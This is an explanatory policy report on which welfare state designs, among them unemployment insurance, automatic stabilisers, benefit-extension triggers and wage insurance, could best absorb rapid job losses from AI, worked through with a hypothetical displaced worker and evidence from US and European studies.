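# Which Welfare State Designs Would Best Absorb Rapid Job Losses from AI

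## The shock, the instruments and how to judge them

A welfare state is the set of public programmes through which a government protects people against the loss of income that comes with unemployment, sickness, old age or poverty. Every rich country has one, and no two are alike. Denmark pays a laid-off worker for up to two years, most US states for up to six months. Germany finances its unemployment benefits mainly from charges on wages, Australia from general taxation. The United States spends less than a fifth as much on training and employment services, relative to the size of its economy, as the average advanced country, according to figures that the economists Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) cite in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*

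Governments designed most of these arrangements for recessions, illness and old age. Artificial intelligence (AI) might instead eliminate many jobs quickly and permanently in a few occupations. No country has yet faced mass unemployment caused by AI, so the evidence on which designs would work has to come from other shocks, chiefly trade competition, earlier automation and ordinary recessions. Each of these only partly resembles the feared AI shock.

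### Four features of a shock

Displacement is the loss of a job because the employer no longer wants the work done, not because of the worker's conduct. It happens every month in every economy, and most of it calls for no special policy. The harm from a wave of displacement depends on its size, its speed, its concentration in particular occupations, industries or places, and its persistence, meaning whether the jobs come back.

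Forecasts of the shock's size vary widely. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey study, estimates that about 11 million US workers in declining occupations, roughly 7% of American employment, may need to move to different jobs, within a range of 6 to 16 million. Moving 11 million people would average 1.1 million a year over ten years but 5.5 million a year over two, which would be much harder for unemployment offices to handle.

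Speed matters because of retirement. Dynan and colleagues point out that when demand for a skill fades gradually, some of the workers who have it retire and newcomers enter other fields, so employers lay off fewer people. A rough calculation shows how strong the effect is. Suppose an occupation has one million workers and a career lasts forty years, so that about 25,000 people retire each year. If demand for the work shrinks by 2% a year, 20,000 jobs go, and employers can shed all of them by leaving retirees' posts empty. If demand drops by 20% in a single year, 200,000 jobs go. Retirement takes care of an eighth of them, and some 175,000 people have to look for other work at the same moment, many of them in mid-career. Yet ten years of the slow decline remove nearly as many jobs as one year of the fast one. (The slow version has its victims too. They are the young people whom employers would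 otherwise have hired.)

In a concentrated shock, job losses fall on a few occupations, industries or places within a short time. Displaced workers then compete for the same few openings, and the experience that earned them a good wage loses its value with all employers at once. Forecasters disagree about where an AI shock would concentrate. Ramírez and colleagues expect more than 70% of declining employment to be in the bottom two-fifths of the wage scale, mainly in office support, retail and transport, whereas much of the public worry is about well-paid office professionals. Who loses their jobs matters for policy because many unemployment benefits are capped, and a cap reduces a displaced lawyer's benefit far more than a displaced cashier's.

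### Three kinds of shock

Job-loss shocks fall into three cases that call for different remedies. A cyclical shock passes when demand recovers. A structural shock removes the jobs for good, and the economy then either creates enough other work or does not.

In a temporary recession, customers spend less and firms lay people off. When spending recovers, the same firms want mostly the same workers back, so policy has to support people for the months in between.

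A lasting shift between occupations is different because waiting does not help. There is enough work, but it is in other occupations, often in another industry and at a different wage. The McKinsey forecast fits this case. McKinsey thinks the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. But it also finds that only about one in seven of the workers who must move could do so with little or no retraining, and that roughly 85% of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate.

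The third case is a permanent shortage of jobs, in which retraining cannot get everyone back into work. Dynan and colleagues imagine a version in which unemployment ends up 2 percentage points higher and the share of people in the labour force 4 points lower, with all the extra income going to owners of capital. The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, would then fall steeply. Besides unemployment benefits, their possible responses include subsidies for private jobs, public jobs caring for children and old people, earlier retirement, shorter working weeks, and a universal basic income, which is a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. They put the cost of a basic income of $15,000 a year at more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defence and interest.

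At first, the three are hard to tell apart. Neither a laid-off bookkeeper nor the official who approves the benefit knows whether the old firm will be hiring again in spring. A government that mistakes a lasting shift for a recession pays people to wait for jobs that are not coming, while the opposite mistake leads it to retrain people out of occupations that were about to recover.

### How things stand in late 2026

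The US unemployment rate shows no AI shock, but the rate can fall even when jobs are being lost. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment still fell to 4.0%, because about 178,000 people left the labour force that month, as Rainey (2026) explains in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. The labour force had already been shrinking and was 1 million smaller than a year before. Economists disagreed about the report. One called it "awesomely strong", arguing that nearly everybody who wants a job has one. Whoever is right, a benefit that switches on only when the unemployment rate rises could fail to respond to job losses.

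White-collar employment looks weaker than total employment. The core white-collar sectors, with 34 million jobs or about 22% of US employment, added an average of 49,000 jobs a month in the decade to April 2023 and have since lost an average of 19,000 a month, according to Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026). The most discussed estimate, reported in Irwin and Brown's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), is that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic growth would predict. It comes from the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, an organisation co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. White-collar employment has dropped by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from workers employers never hired, not from layoffs,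 so these workers have no lost wage for a benefit to replace.

The figure of 1.5 million is the gap between the actual count of about 31.9 million jobs and the roughly 33.4 million there would have been if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued, so it depends on the choice of trend and sectors. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's own chief economist, had earlier estimated twice as many, with about 2 million missing in professional and business services, 735,000 in finance and 246,000 in information. The drop of 700,000 is more reliable because it doesn't depend on a hypothetical trend.

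The cause of the decline is less certain than its size. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the unwinding of the pandemic hiring boom may have contributed. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) notes that the output of these sectors kept growing while their employment shrank, which doesn't fit an ordinary recession, but it also dates the start of the decline to well before the recent advances in AI. Two findings point towards AI. In industries that use it widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed in the economy at large. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), which uses records from the largest US payroll software provider, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by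 13% relative to other workers, even after allowing for shocks to individual firms.

Studies of exposure show which occupations AI could affect, but not which employers use it. To study actual use in Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants, journalists and office clerks. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours up to December 2024, and compared how the earnings of chatbot users and non-users had changed since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Users whose employers encouraged the tools earned about 9% more than comparable non-users, but this gap predated the chatbots. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, the estimated effect on earnings and hours was zero, and the data ruled out an average effect larger than 2%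 in either direction. This held even for daily users and for people who reported saving more than an hour a day.

Denmark also saw early-career jobs decline in several exposed occupations, but young workers' share of employment fell no more in workplaces that encouraged chatbots than in others. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that chatbots could explain at most 0.14 percentage points of a fall of about 0.6. Workers did take on new tasks, such as checking AI output, and chatbot users were somewhat more likely to have switched occupation, usually for better pay. Danish firms can hire and fire cheaply, so strict dismissal rules do not explain why employment held steady.

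This is the strongest evidence against the view that AI was already displacing workers by 2024, but it has two limits. If managers everywhere stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to do the work, users and non-users would have cut hiring alike and the comparison would miss it. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that such anticipation would push their estimates towards zero. The records also stop at the end of 2024, and AI has improved greatly since. Renault (2025), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Denmark's Labor Market*, a paper for the International Monetary Fund, puts about a fifth of the Danish workforce at risk of displacement, with women, graduates and private-sector employees the most vulnerable. This does not contradict Humlum and Vestergaard's null result, because Renault estimates what AI might do to occupations, while they measured what it had done to earnings.

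So far, the decline in American white-collar jobs has been modest (1.5 million jobs, or about 1% of employment), slow and concentrated, and nobody yet knows whether it will last. A welfare state that copes with this decline may still be unable to cope with a faster one.

### The instruments

Unemployment insurance pays jobless people a share of their previous wage, known as the replacement rate, for a limited time while they look for work. It is an automatic stabiliser, a tax or benefit that cushions falling incomes without a new decision by government. Income tax is another, since people who earn less owe less. The income stabilisation coefficient is the share of a fall in market income that taxes and benefits absorb automatically. With a coefficient of 0.4, a household whose market income drops by $10,000 ends up $6,000 poorer. Some systems add a trigger, a rule that extends or raises benefits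 when a statistic such as the unemployment rate crosses a set level.

Wage insurance temporarily pays displaced workers part of the gap between their old wage and a lower wage in a new job. The United States offered it to workers aged 50 and over through Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), its programme for people who lost jobs to trade, which is closed to anyone laid off after June 2022. AI has revived interest in the idea. The group RAISE US will test wage insurance in four states, alongside incentives for firms to retrain workers instead of laying them off, according to Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push* (2026). AI companies help fund this work, but not the group's policy lab.

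Active labour market policy is public spending on job search help, training and subsidised work. Flexicurity, for which Denmark is known, combines it with generous unemployment benefits and rules that let firms lay off workers easily. The state is then responsible for supporting those workers and getting them back into work. Short-time work instead tries to prevent dismissals. The state pays workers whose employer has cut their hours, so that the employer keeps them on.

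Welfare systems also differ in who pays and who qualifies. In a contribution-based system, charges on wages finance most of the benefits, and workers qualify through their contribution records. In a tax-funded system, the money comes from general taxation, and people qualify by residence, need or citizenship.

Every country mixes these instruments. Germany has contribution-based unemployment insurance, a tax-funded minimum income for people who do not qualify or have used up their entitlement, and a long tradition of short-time work. The United States finances unemployment insurance from a payroll tax on employers and food assistance from general revenue. This makes it harder to draw lessons from national experience, because a country that comes through a recession well has used several instruments at once.

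### One worker and six tests

A single hypothetical case makes the designs easier to compare. The standard worker earns $60,000 a year, loses the job, is out of work for nine months and then takes a job at $42,000. Nine months without pay cost the worker $45,000. The new job pays $18,000 a year less, a cut of 30%, so after two and a half years in it the worker has lost another $45,000. Five years after the layoff, if neither wage has changed, the total loss is $121,500. Nearly two-thirds of that came after the worker found the new job, when unemployment statistics no longer counted them as unemployed.

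Six tests apply to every design.

| Test | The question to put | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Income replaced | How much of the lost income does the worker get back, and for how long? | Replacement rate, months of payment |
| Spending kept up | Does the design stop one group's job losses from spreading to the shops and firms they bought from? | Income stabilisation coefficient |
| Return to work | How soon do people find jobs, and how good are the jobs? | Time out of work, earnings years later |
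| Coverage and speed | Who qualifies, and how long do they wait? | Share of the displaced who receive help, time to first payment |
| Funding under stress | Does the money still come in when payrolls shrink and claims rise? | Revenue and reserves in a downturn |
| Political support | Will voters keep the design once it becomes expensive? | Votes, opinion surveys, the record of past cuts |

For the standard worker, a benefit of half the old wage for six months comes to $15,000, or about an eighth of the five-year loss. A longer benefit would replace more income but might slow the return to work. Dynan and colleagues cite research by Marinescu and Skandalis showing that unemployed people search harder, and accept lower wages, as their benefits run out. They also cite Landais, Michaillat and Saez, who found that the best replacement rate is higher when jobs are scarce. The right balance therefore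 depends on the kind of shock, because in a permanent shortage there may be no $42,000 job to find.

There is also a trade-off between coverage and funding. Paying only those who lose their jobs to AI would save money, but an official would have to decide whether a paralegal lost their job because of software, a merger or a bad year. As a compromise, Dynan and colleagues suggest that wage insurance cover people whose losses show signs of structural change, such as a mass layoff, falling employment in the occupation or a large drop in pay after re-employment. With a 30% pay cut, the standard worker would have a good claim on the last ground, whatever caused the layoff.

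## The case for stronger unemployment insurance and automatic stabilisers

The economist Martha Gimbel argued in 2025, in The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, that the United States already has the right tool for job losses from AI in unemployment insurance, and should repair it. Many other proposals begin with something new, such as a universal basic income or a dedicated programme for people whom software has replaced. Unemployment insurance already operates in all 50 states. Laid-off workers do not have to prove why their work disappeared, and spending on benefits rises with layoffs without a vote in Congress.

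Gimbel's main reason is that nobody knows which occupations AI will hit. About a decade ago the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton suggested that people should stop training as radiologists because AI would take over the work. Radiology jobs are now more popular than ever. If Congress had voted wage or training subsidies for radiologists then, the money would have gone to people who turned out not to need it. A scheme that pays whoever has lost a job avoids that mistake, so Gimbel sees no need for "Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders."

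The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for workers, makes a similar case in *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, published in October 2026. It wants higher and longer benefits, broader and more uniform eligibility, and better incentives for employers to let workers claim. It also warns that a separate programme for people who lose jobs to AI would require officials to decide who qualifies and Congress to keep renewing it. TAA, for example, closed to newly laid-off workers when its authorisation lapsed.

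The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, another think tank, argues in *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) that uncertainty about the pace of job losses is no excuse for failing to help workers today. In another Equitable Growth publication, *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, Monroe (2026) argues that sweeping displacement would require other policies as well as unemployment insurance. Gimbel might not object, as she claims only that unemployment insurance is the first backstop.

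The argument is weakest where employers stop hiring instead of laying people off, as they have so far in American white-collar work. Spending on unemployment insurance rises with layoffs, so it could miss much of an AI shock that left graduates without a first job.

### From lost wages to lost customers

Unemployment insurance is officially meant to steady the economy as well as replace lost wages. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* (2024), it steadies the economy because unemployed people spend their benefits.

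Suppose an insurer in a small city lays off 1,000 people, each earning the standard worker's $60,000 a year. Together they lose $5 million a month in pay. Some have savings and keep spending much as before. The rest cut back within weeks, on restaurants and car repairs first, and those businesses then need fewer staff. If the benefit replaces half of the pay, the households get back $2.5 million a month, and their taxes fall as well. Local businesses then lose fewer customers and lay off fewer workers.

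The income stabilisation coefficient measures how much of the first loss the state absorbs. Dolls, Fuest and Peichl (2009), in *Automatic Stabilizers and Economic Crisis*, define it as

τ = 1 − ΔD / ΔM = (ΔT + ΔS − ΔB) / ΔM

where Δ means "change in", M is market income, D is disposable income, T is direct taxes, S is social insurance contributions and B is cash benefits. The standard worker earns $5,000 a month. Suppose that taxes and contributions take $1,000 of it, which leaves $4,000. After the layoff the worker pays no tax and receives a benefit of $2,500 (ignoring any tax on the benefit itself). Market income has dropped by $5,000 but disposable income by only $1,500, so the coefficient is 1 − 1,500/5,000, or 0.7. If the benefit runs out after 26 weeks, disposable income falls to zero and the coefficient to 0.2, which represents only the tax that the worker no longer pays. A coefficient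 for a single month can therefore look high in a system that gives little help over a long spell without work.

The coefficient is lower across a whole population because many unemployed people receive less than half their former pay, or nothing. Dolls, Fuest and Peichl estimated it with computer models that apply each country's tax and benefit rules to a representative sample of its households. They used the rules in force before 2008 to exclude the effect of emergency measures, and simulated two shocks. The first cut every household's gross income by 5%. The second raised the unemployment rate by 5 percentage points, so some households lost a great deal and most lost nothing. The figures below come from the later published version, which has the same title (Dolls, Fuest and Peichl, 2012).

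| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a 5% income shock absorbed | 38% | 32% |
| Share of an unemployment shock absorbed | 47% | 34% |
| Fall in demand prevented, as a share of the shock | up to 30% | up to 20% |

The two systems absorb similar shares of an across-the-board pay cut, and in the 2009 version the American personal income tax on its own absorbed more than the European average. The gap is wider for job losses, because European unemployment benefits are more generous. Mass displacement by AI would resemble the job-loss shock much more than the pay cut. Within Europe, the share of the income shock absorbed in the 2009 version ranged from 25% in Estonia to 56% in Denmark.

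The demand figures are lower because Dolls and colleagues assumed that only households with little wealth cut their spending when their income falls. In one of their two methods, these were households with savings worth less than two months of disposable income. Everyone else is assumed to draw on savings or borrow until their income recovers. That is reasonable for a recession, but an accountant who expects to earn 30% less for the rest of a career will cut spending even with large savings, and six months of benefits will do little to change that. In a structural shock, benefits would still protect poorer households' spending but would do less to hold up the spending of better-off households.

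More recent European estimates are similar on average. *The Extent and Composition of Automatic Stabilization in EU Countries* (2023) puts the EU's income stabilisation at 41.3% in 2019. Within each country the share was similar for rich and poor households, but it came mainly from lower tax bills for high earners and from benefits for low earners.

However, automatic stabilisers absorb a shock only for as long as the government can afford to leave their rules unchanged. Dolls, Fuest and colleagues' *Fiscal Consolidation and Automatic Stabilization* estimates the share of income shocks absorbed in the eurozone, including the effects of tax rises and benefit changes that governments made during the eurozone crisis. That share fell from 48% in 2008 to 24% in 2011. In some of the worst-hit countries it turned negative in certain years, meaning that policy made household losses larger.

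### Which stabilisers matter

These estimates hold everything else constant, including interest rates and hiring. *The Role of Automatic Stabilizers in the U.S. Business Cycle* (2016), by the economists Alisdair McKay and Ricardo Reis, lets these vary. It simulates business cycles with and without the stabilisers, using a model with households of different incomes and savings, firms that change prices slowly and a central bank that sets interest rates. Supporting demand by propping up disposable income, the usual argument for stabilisers, played a negligible role in the model. Programmes that reduce inequality or insure people against personal misfortune could do more. Overall, the American stabilisers steadied consumption but hardly changed the swings in output. They mattered more when interest rates were at zero and the central bank could not cut them.

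In *Optimal Automatic Stabilizers* (2021), McKay and Reis found that taking economic stability into account raised the best replacement rate for unemployment benefits by 13 percentage points in their calibration to the United States, but made almost no difference to how progressive the income tax should be. Effects on the wider economy should therefore influence the generosity of unemployment insurance more than the progressivity of income tax, the other big stabiliser.

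Whether the result carries over to AI depends on interest rates. Dynan and colleagues point out that if the gains from AI go mostly to rich owners of capital, who save much of their income, demand could fall short of what the economy can produce for years, not only in recessions. Rates might then spend long periods near zero, where McKay and Reis found stabilisers most useful. If an investment boom kept rates high instead, the case for stronger benefits would rest more on protecting people who lose their jobs than on protecting the economy.

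### The standard worker and the cap

Laid-off workers typically get about half of their former wage, up to a weekly maximum set by their state, according to Dynan and colleagues. At half pay, the standard worker receives $577 a week, or $15,000 over 26 weeks, but most will get less because of the cap. Ten states paid an average of less than $300 a week in 2023, according to *The Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act Will Help Workers*, from the National Employment Law Project (NELP), which campaigns for the unemployed. Florida and North Carolina paid for at most 12 weeks, and 55% of recipients there used up their benefits before they found work. A state that paid the standard worker $300 a week for 12 weeks would replace $3,600 of a five-year loss of $121,500.

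Everyone who earns enough to reach the benefit cap receives the same amount, so the replacement rate falls as pay rises above that point. The table first assumes a cap of $500 a week. It then applies the minimum standards in the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act*, a bill that Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, introduced in October 2026. The bill would require states to replace at least 75% of a claimant's wage, up to a cap no lower than two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage. The example assumes an average of $1,400 a week, which gives a cap of $933.

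| Old salary | Weekly benefit at half pay, $500 cap | Share of old wage | Weekly benefit under the bill | Share of old wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $385 | 50% | $577 | 75% |
| $60,000 | $500 | 43% | $865 | 75% |
| $100,000 | $500 | 26% | $933 | 49% |
| $150,000 | $500 | 17% | $933 | 32% |

Even under the bill, the $150,000 worker would get less than a third of the old wage. There is a decent argument for capping benefits, since well-paid people tend to have savings and a government with limited money may prefer to spend it on those without. But if AI displaces many office professionals, the cap will limit benefits for the group that accounts for most of the lost income. Lower tax bills would fill some of the gap in the stabilisation statistics, but they would not help a former manager with no income pay a mortgage. If, however, McKinsey is right that most of the declining jobs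 are in the bottom two-fifths of the wage scale, how long benefits last is a bigger problem than the cap.

### Triggers and the Wyden bill

The standard worker is out of work for 39 weeks, but the usual benefit stops after 26. A trigger that extends benefits in downturns is meant to cover this gap, and the United States already has one. Its Extended Benefits programme adds 13 or 20 weeks after regular benefits run out, depending on state law and economic conditions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* for the current Congress.

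Wyden's bill would lengthen the extensions and pay for them entirely from federal funds, which would relieve the state trust funds. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) explains that it builds on an earlier bill. *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025), from Senator Bennet's office, sets out the earlier version's full schedule of extensions.

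| Three-month average unemployment rate | Extra weeks of benefits |
|---|---|
| 5.5% | 13 |
| 6.5% | 26 |
| 7.5% | 39 |
| 8.5% | 52 |

Two other conditions would trigger the first 13 weeks. One is that the national unemployment rate rises at least half a percentage point above its lowest three-month average of the past year, which catches a sudden downturn while unemployment is still low. The other is that at least 5% of a state's labour force is drawing benefits. The older bill would also let people finish an extension they had begun even if the rate then fell, and would require every state to run short-time work.

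Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports that under the new bill benefits could last 52 weeks at 8.5% unemployment, compared with up to 26 now. CBS News also describes a doubling to 52 weeks in *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). The 52-week figure needs some care, because the 2025 version added 52 weeks to the regular 26, which would have totalled 78.

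A rough calculation suggests that an AI shock would not easily set off these triggers. McKinsey estimates that 11 million workers may have to move to different jobs. If each spent nine months out of work, like the standard worker, and the moves were spread over ten years, about 825,000 would be unemployed at any one time, or half a percentage point of a labour force of roughly 170 million. That would raise the unemployment rate from November's 4.0% to about 4.5%, a full point below the first step and on the borderline of the sudden-rise rule. If the moves were spread over two years, about 4.1 million would be unemployed at once and the rate would be around 6.4%. That would bring 13 extra weeks of benefits, just enough to cover the standard worker's nine months, but not the 26 extra weeks that begin at 6.5%.

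The calculation also assumes that everybody who loses a job keeps looking for another. People who give up drop out of the unemployment rate, as happened in November. A trigger based on state unemployment rates works well when a car plant closes and damages the regional economy. But Dynan and colleagues expect AI to hit particular occupations across the whole country, which could leave hundreds of thousands of clerks out of work without raising any one state's rate by much. A trigger tied to employment within an occupation would detect these losses, but it would be harder to run because somebody would have to decide which occupation each claimant belongs to.

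For structural losses, Wyden proposes a separate programme, Transition Wages, which Blake reports would give people displaced by technological change up to 26 more weeks of support while they retrain. This brings back the question of why a particular job disappeared, which Gimbel wanted to keep out of the system. For people with no wage record, the bill has a jobseeker's allowance, set in the 2025 version at $250 a week for up to 26 weeks, or longer when unemployment was high. New entrants and the self-employed could claim it. The allowance would reach graduates who cannot find work, but it would cover little more than rent in most cities.

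The bill is a draft, and Blake thought it was unlikely to get through the Republican-controlled Finance Committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first.

### Do benefits slow the search for work?

A long-standing objection to generous benefits is that they reduce the pressure to find a job, and there is good evidence for it. Ioana Marinescu and Daphné Skandalis, in *Unemployment Insurance and Job Search Behavior* (2021), linked French administrative records to the activity of more than 400,000 unemployed people on a job search website. They followed the same people over time and compared them with unemployed people who received no benefits. Search effort rose by at least 50% in the year before benefits ran out and stayed high afterwards. Target wages fell by at least 2.4%. People therefore responded much more by searching harder than by lowering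 their target wages.

The harm from reduced job search depends on whether more searching would create more employment. Suppose ten laid-off bookkeepers apply for two jobs. If one sends twice as many applications, that person's chances improve and the other nine people's get worse, but two people are hired either way. The standard theory of unemployment insurance weighs the value of insurance against the loss from reduced search. *A Macroeconomic Approach to Optimal Unemployment Insurance* (2018), by Camille Landais, Pascal Michaillat and Emmanuel Saez, adds the effect of benefits on how hard it is for other people to find a job. Generous benefits may make it easier by reducing competition for jobs, or harder by pushing up wages and discouraging employers from creating jobs. They interpret the American evidence as showing that the effect on competition is stronger, and conclude that benefits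 should be more generous in slumps than in booms.

The largest test of whether generous benefits discourage work came in 2020, when Congress added a flat $600 a week to every unemployment benefit from spring until the end of July. The standard worker would have received $577 plus $600, slightly more than the old wage of $1,154 a week. Someone who had earned $30,000 a year would have received about one and a half times the old wage. Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra calculated at the time that more than two-thirds of eligible workers could get more from benefits than they had earned. In *Spending and Job-Finding Impacts of Expanded Unemployment Benefits* (2024), Ganong and colleagues used bank account records to show that households spent much more and that the effect on how fast they found work was small.

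This evidence is strong for a short, severe shock but weaker for AI. Many of the unemployed in 2020 were waiting for their old employer to reopen, the virus kept others at home, and everybody knew that the supplement would soon end. A bookkeeper whose occupation is shrinking has no employer to wait for, and every month spent looking for another bookkeeping job delays the move into other work. The right response therefore depends on the kind of shock. In a recession or a permanent shortage of jobs, longer benefits do little harm to employment because there are too few vacancies anyway. In a lasting shift between occupations, the vacancies are in other fields, and long benefits without conditions could keep people looking for work in their old one. Dynan and colleagues suggest that the government might make extended benefits conditional on retraining or other steps towards a new job.

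The Trump administration has proposed a different condition, which would require claimants to carry out more job searches each week, according to CBS News' *Trump administration proposes stricter work search rules to qualify for unemployment benefits* (2026). That makes sense where firms cannot fill their vacancies. But if the ten bookkeepers are competing for two jobs, more searching would give employers more applications to read without increasing the number of people hired.

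A permanent pay cut makes the incentive problem worse than the 2020 evidence implies. Under Wyden's 75% rule, the standard worker would receive $865 a week while unemployed, but the new job at $42,000 a year pays $808 a week. Taking it would reduce the worker's income immediately. Over the rest of the five years, the worker would also earn $76,500 less than in the old job, and unemployment insurance would cover none of that loss. The worker therefore has good reason to hold out until the benefit runs out. A lower replacement rate would weaken that incentive but cause more hardship during the search. The alternative is to keep paying something after the worker has taken the job.

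## The case for wage insurance

Wage insurance pays people who have already found a new job, and only if it pays less than the old one. The formula is

payment = s × (old wage − new wage)

where s is the share of the gap that the government covers. A time limit ends the payments, typically after two years, and a cap may limit the total. The standard worker's gap is $18,000 a year. If the government covers half, the payment is $9,000 a year and the worker's income is $51,000.

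The payment also removes the reason to put off taking a job until a generous benefit runs out. With wage insurance, the new job would bring in $981 a week, compared with $865 in benefits under Wyden's 75% rule, so the worker's income would rise as soon as they took it.

Private insurers sell little or no wage insurance. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) suggest two reasons in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*. People who expect to lose their jobs would be the most eager to buy it, which would make policies expensive for everyone else, and workers cannot easily pledge their future earnings as collateral. A government would therefore probably have to provide wage insurance.

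### What the American scheme paid

The permanent version of TAA's wage insurance began in 2009 and covered half the gap between a worker's old and new wages for up to two years. After 2011 it paid at most $10,000 in total, and nothing to anyone whose new job paid more than $50,000 a year. The two years began when the worker took a new job or ran out of unemployment benefits, whichever came first.

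The standard worker would run out of benefits after six months and start the new job after nine, with 21 months left in the two-year eligibility period. At $750 a month, the payments would reach the $10,000 cap after a little over 13 months and cover about 8% of the five-year loss of $121,500. Workers who found a job before their benefits ran out had the full two years, which the table assumes.

| Old salary | New salary | Loss over two years | TAA payment over two years | Share of loss replaced |
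|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $32,000 | $16,000 | $8,000 | 50% |
| $60,000 | $42,000 | $36,000 | $10,000 | 28% |
| $100,000 | $48,000 | $104,000 | $10,000 | 10% |
| $100,000 | $60,000 | $80,000 | $0 | 0% |

The average recipient collected about $5,600, and 85% never reached the cap. The limits suited the factory workers who made up much of TAA's caseload, but with those limits wage insurance would do little for a displaced lawyer or software developer. A scheme for office professionals would need a higher cap and a higher pay limit, and would cost more per person.

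### How the payment changes the search for work

Economists usually analyse wage insurance with J. J. McCall's 1970 model of job search. A jobless worker receives wage offers at random and accepts or rejects each one. The worker chooses how hard to search and a reservation wage, the lowest wage worth accepting. Searching harder raises the chance λ of getting an offer in any period, at a cost c(λ) that rises at an increasing rate.

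Hyman and colleagues add wage insurance by assuming that a job at any wage w below the old wage w₀ is worth w + s(w₀ − w) to the worker. The reservation wage r then satisfies

r + s(w₀ − r) − b + c(λ) = λβ ∫ [V(w) − V(r)] dF(w), taken over all wages above r

Here b is the worker's income while unemployed, β is a number just below 1 that discounts the future, V(w) is the lifetime value of a job at wage w, and F describes the range of wages on offer. The left side is what the worker gives up by turning down a job at the reservation wage: the pay, less the benefit, plus the cost of another round of searching. The right side is the expected gain from holding out for something better. The second condition,

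c′(λ) = β ∫ [V(w) − V(r)] dF(w),

sets effort at the point where a little more of it would cost as much as it is worth.

Wage insurance lowers the reservation wage. Suppose the standard worker would refuse anything under $45,000 without it. If the insurance covers half the gap between the new salary and the old $60,000 one, a $30,000 job brings in $45,000. The reservation wage therefore falls towards $30,000, though not all the way, because better offers later would also carry a payment. Waiting for a better offer also becomes less attractive, since each extra dollar of salary below $60,000 adds only 50 cents to the worker's income.

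Wage insurance also makes workers search harder, because it makes a job offer worth more compared with staying unemployed. A flat bonus for finding work quickly also rewards effort, but it does not grow as the new wage falls, so it does less for people who face a large pay cut.

Both effects shorten the time out of work, but the lower reservation wage could leave people in worse jobs. A quicker return can offset this, because wage offers tend to get worse the longer someone is unemployed. In a more realistic version of the model, Hyman and colleagues assume that offers fall by about 2.4% for every quarter out of work, an estimate from German research. In that version, returning sooner makes up for most of the loss from being less choosy, and new wages hardly change. Without this decline in offers, wage insurance shortens unemployment by about 40% less. It should therefore help most where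 skills lose value quickly.

### The American evidence

Only people who accept a pay cut receive wage insurance, so comparing recipients with everyone else would be misleading. Hyman and colleagues instead used TAA's age rule. Workers qualified for wage insurance only if they were at least 50 when they found a new job, while retraining and extended unemployment benefits were open to all ages. People laid off at 49 and at 50 should be similar in other ways, so a jump in employment or earnings at 50 would suggest that wage insurance had an effect. The researchers linked TAA petitions to Census Bureau records of quarterly earnings from 2007 to 2014, covering 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms.

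The rules for disability benefits also loosen at 50, which leads some people to stop working. To separate this effect from that of wage insurance, Hyman and colleagues looked at 48,500 workers in the sample who could not get wage insurance at any age because the Department of Labor had rejected their petitions. Any change at 50 among these workers should reflect the other programmes, so subtracting it from the change among approved workers should leave the effect of wage insurance.

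Two years after the layoff, employment among approved workers was 8.8 percentage points higher for those just above the minimum age for wage insurance than for those just below it, while among rejected workers it was 7.7 points lower. Using both groups, Hyman and colleagues estimate that eligibility raised employment by 8 to 17 points over the first two years, and that the effect faded to zero after four. Over the four years, eligible workers earned $18,260 more in wages than the roughly $68,600 earned by those just too young to qualify, a 27% gain before counting the insurance payments.

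Much of this estimate depends on the rejected group. A chart in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, shows four-year earnings rising by about $10,000 at the age-50 cutoff for approved workers and falling by about $14,000 for rejected ones. (These figures do not add up to $18,260, probably because the combined estimate uses a different range of ages.) If disability rules affected the two groups differently, the true gain could be closer to $10,000. Hyman and colleagues tested this at age 55, when disability rules loosen again but wage insurance does not change. Approved workers' employment and earnings fell at 55 by about as much as rejected workers' had at 50, which is good evidence that the comparison is sound.

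Eligible workers earned more mainly because they spent more time in work. Their first spell without work was about one quarter shorter than the six quarters typical of workers just too young to qualify, and over four years they spent 1.26 fewer quarters out of work. Higher employment accounts for about two-thirds of the extra earnings, or $12,000, which is consistent with what re-employed workers typically earned in that much time. The remaining third comes from higher pay among people with jobs and appears mostly in the fourth year. This part is less certain because the records end in 2014 and cover a fourth year only for workers laid off earlier.

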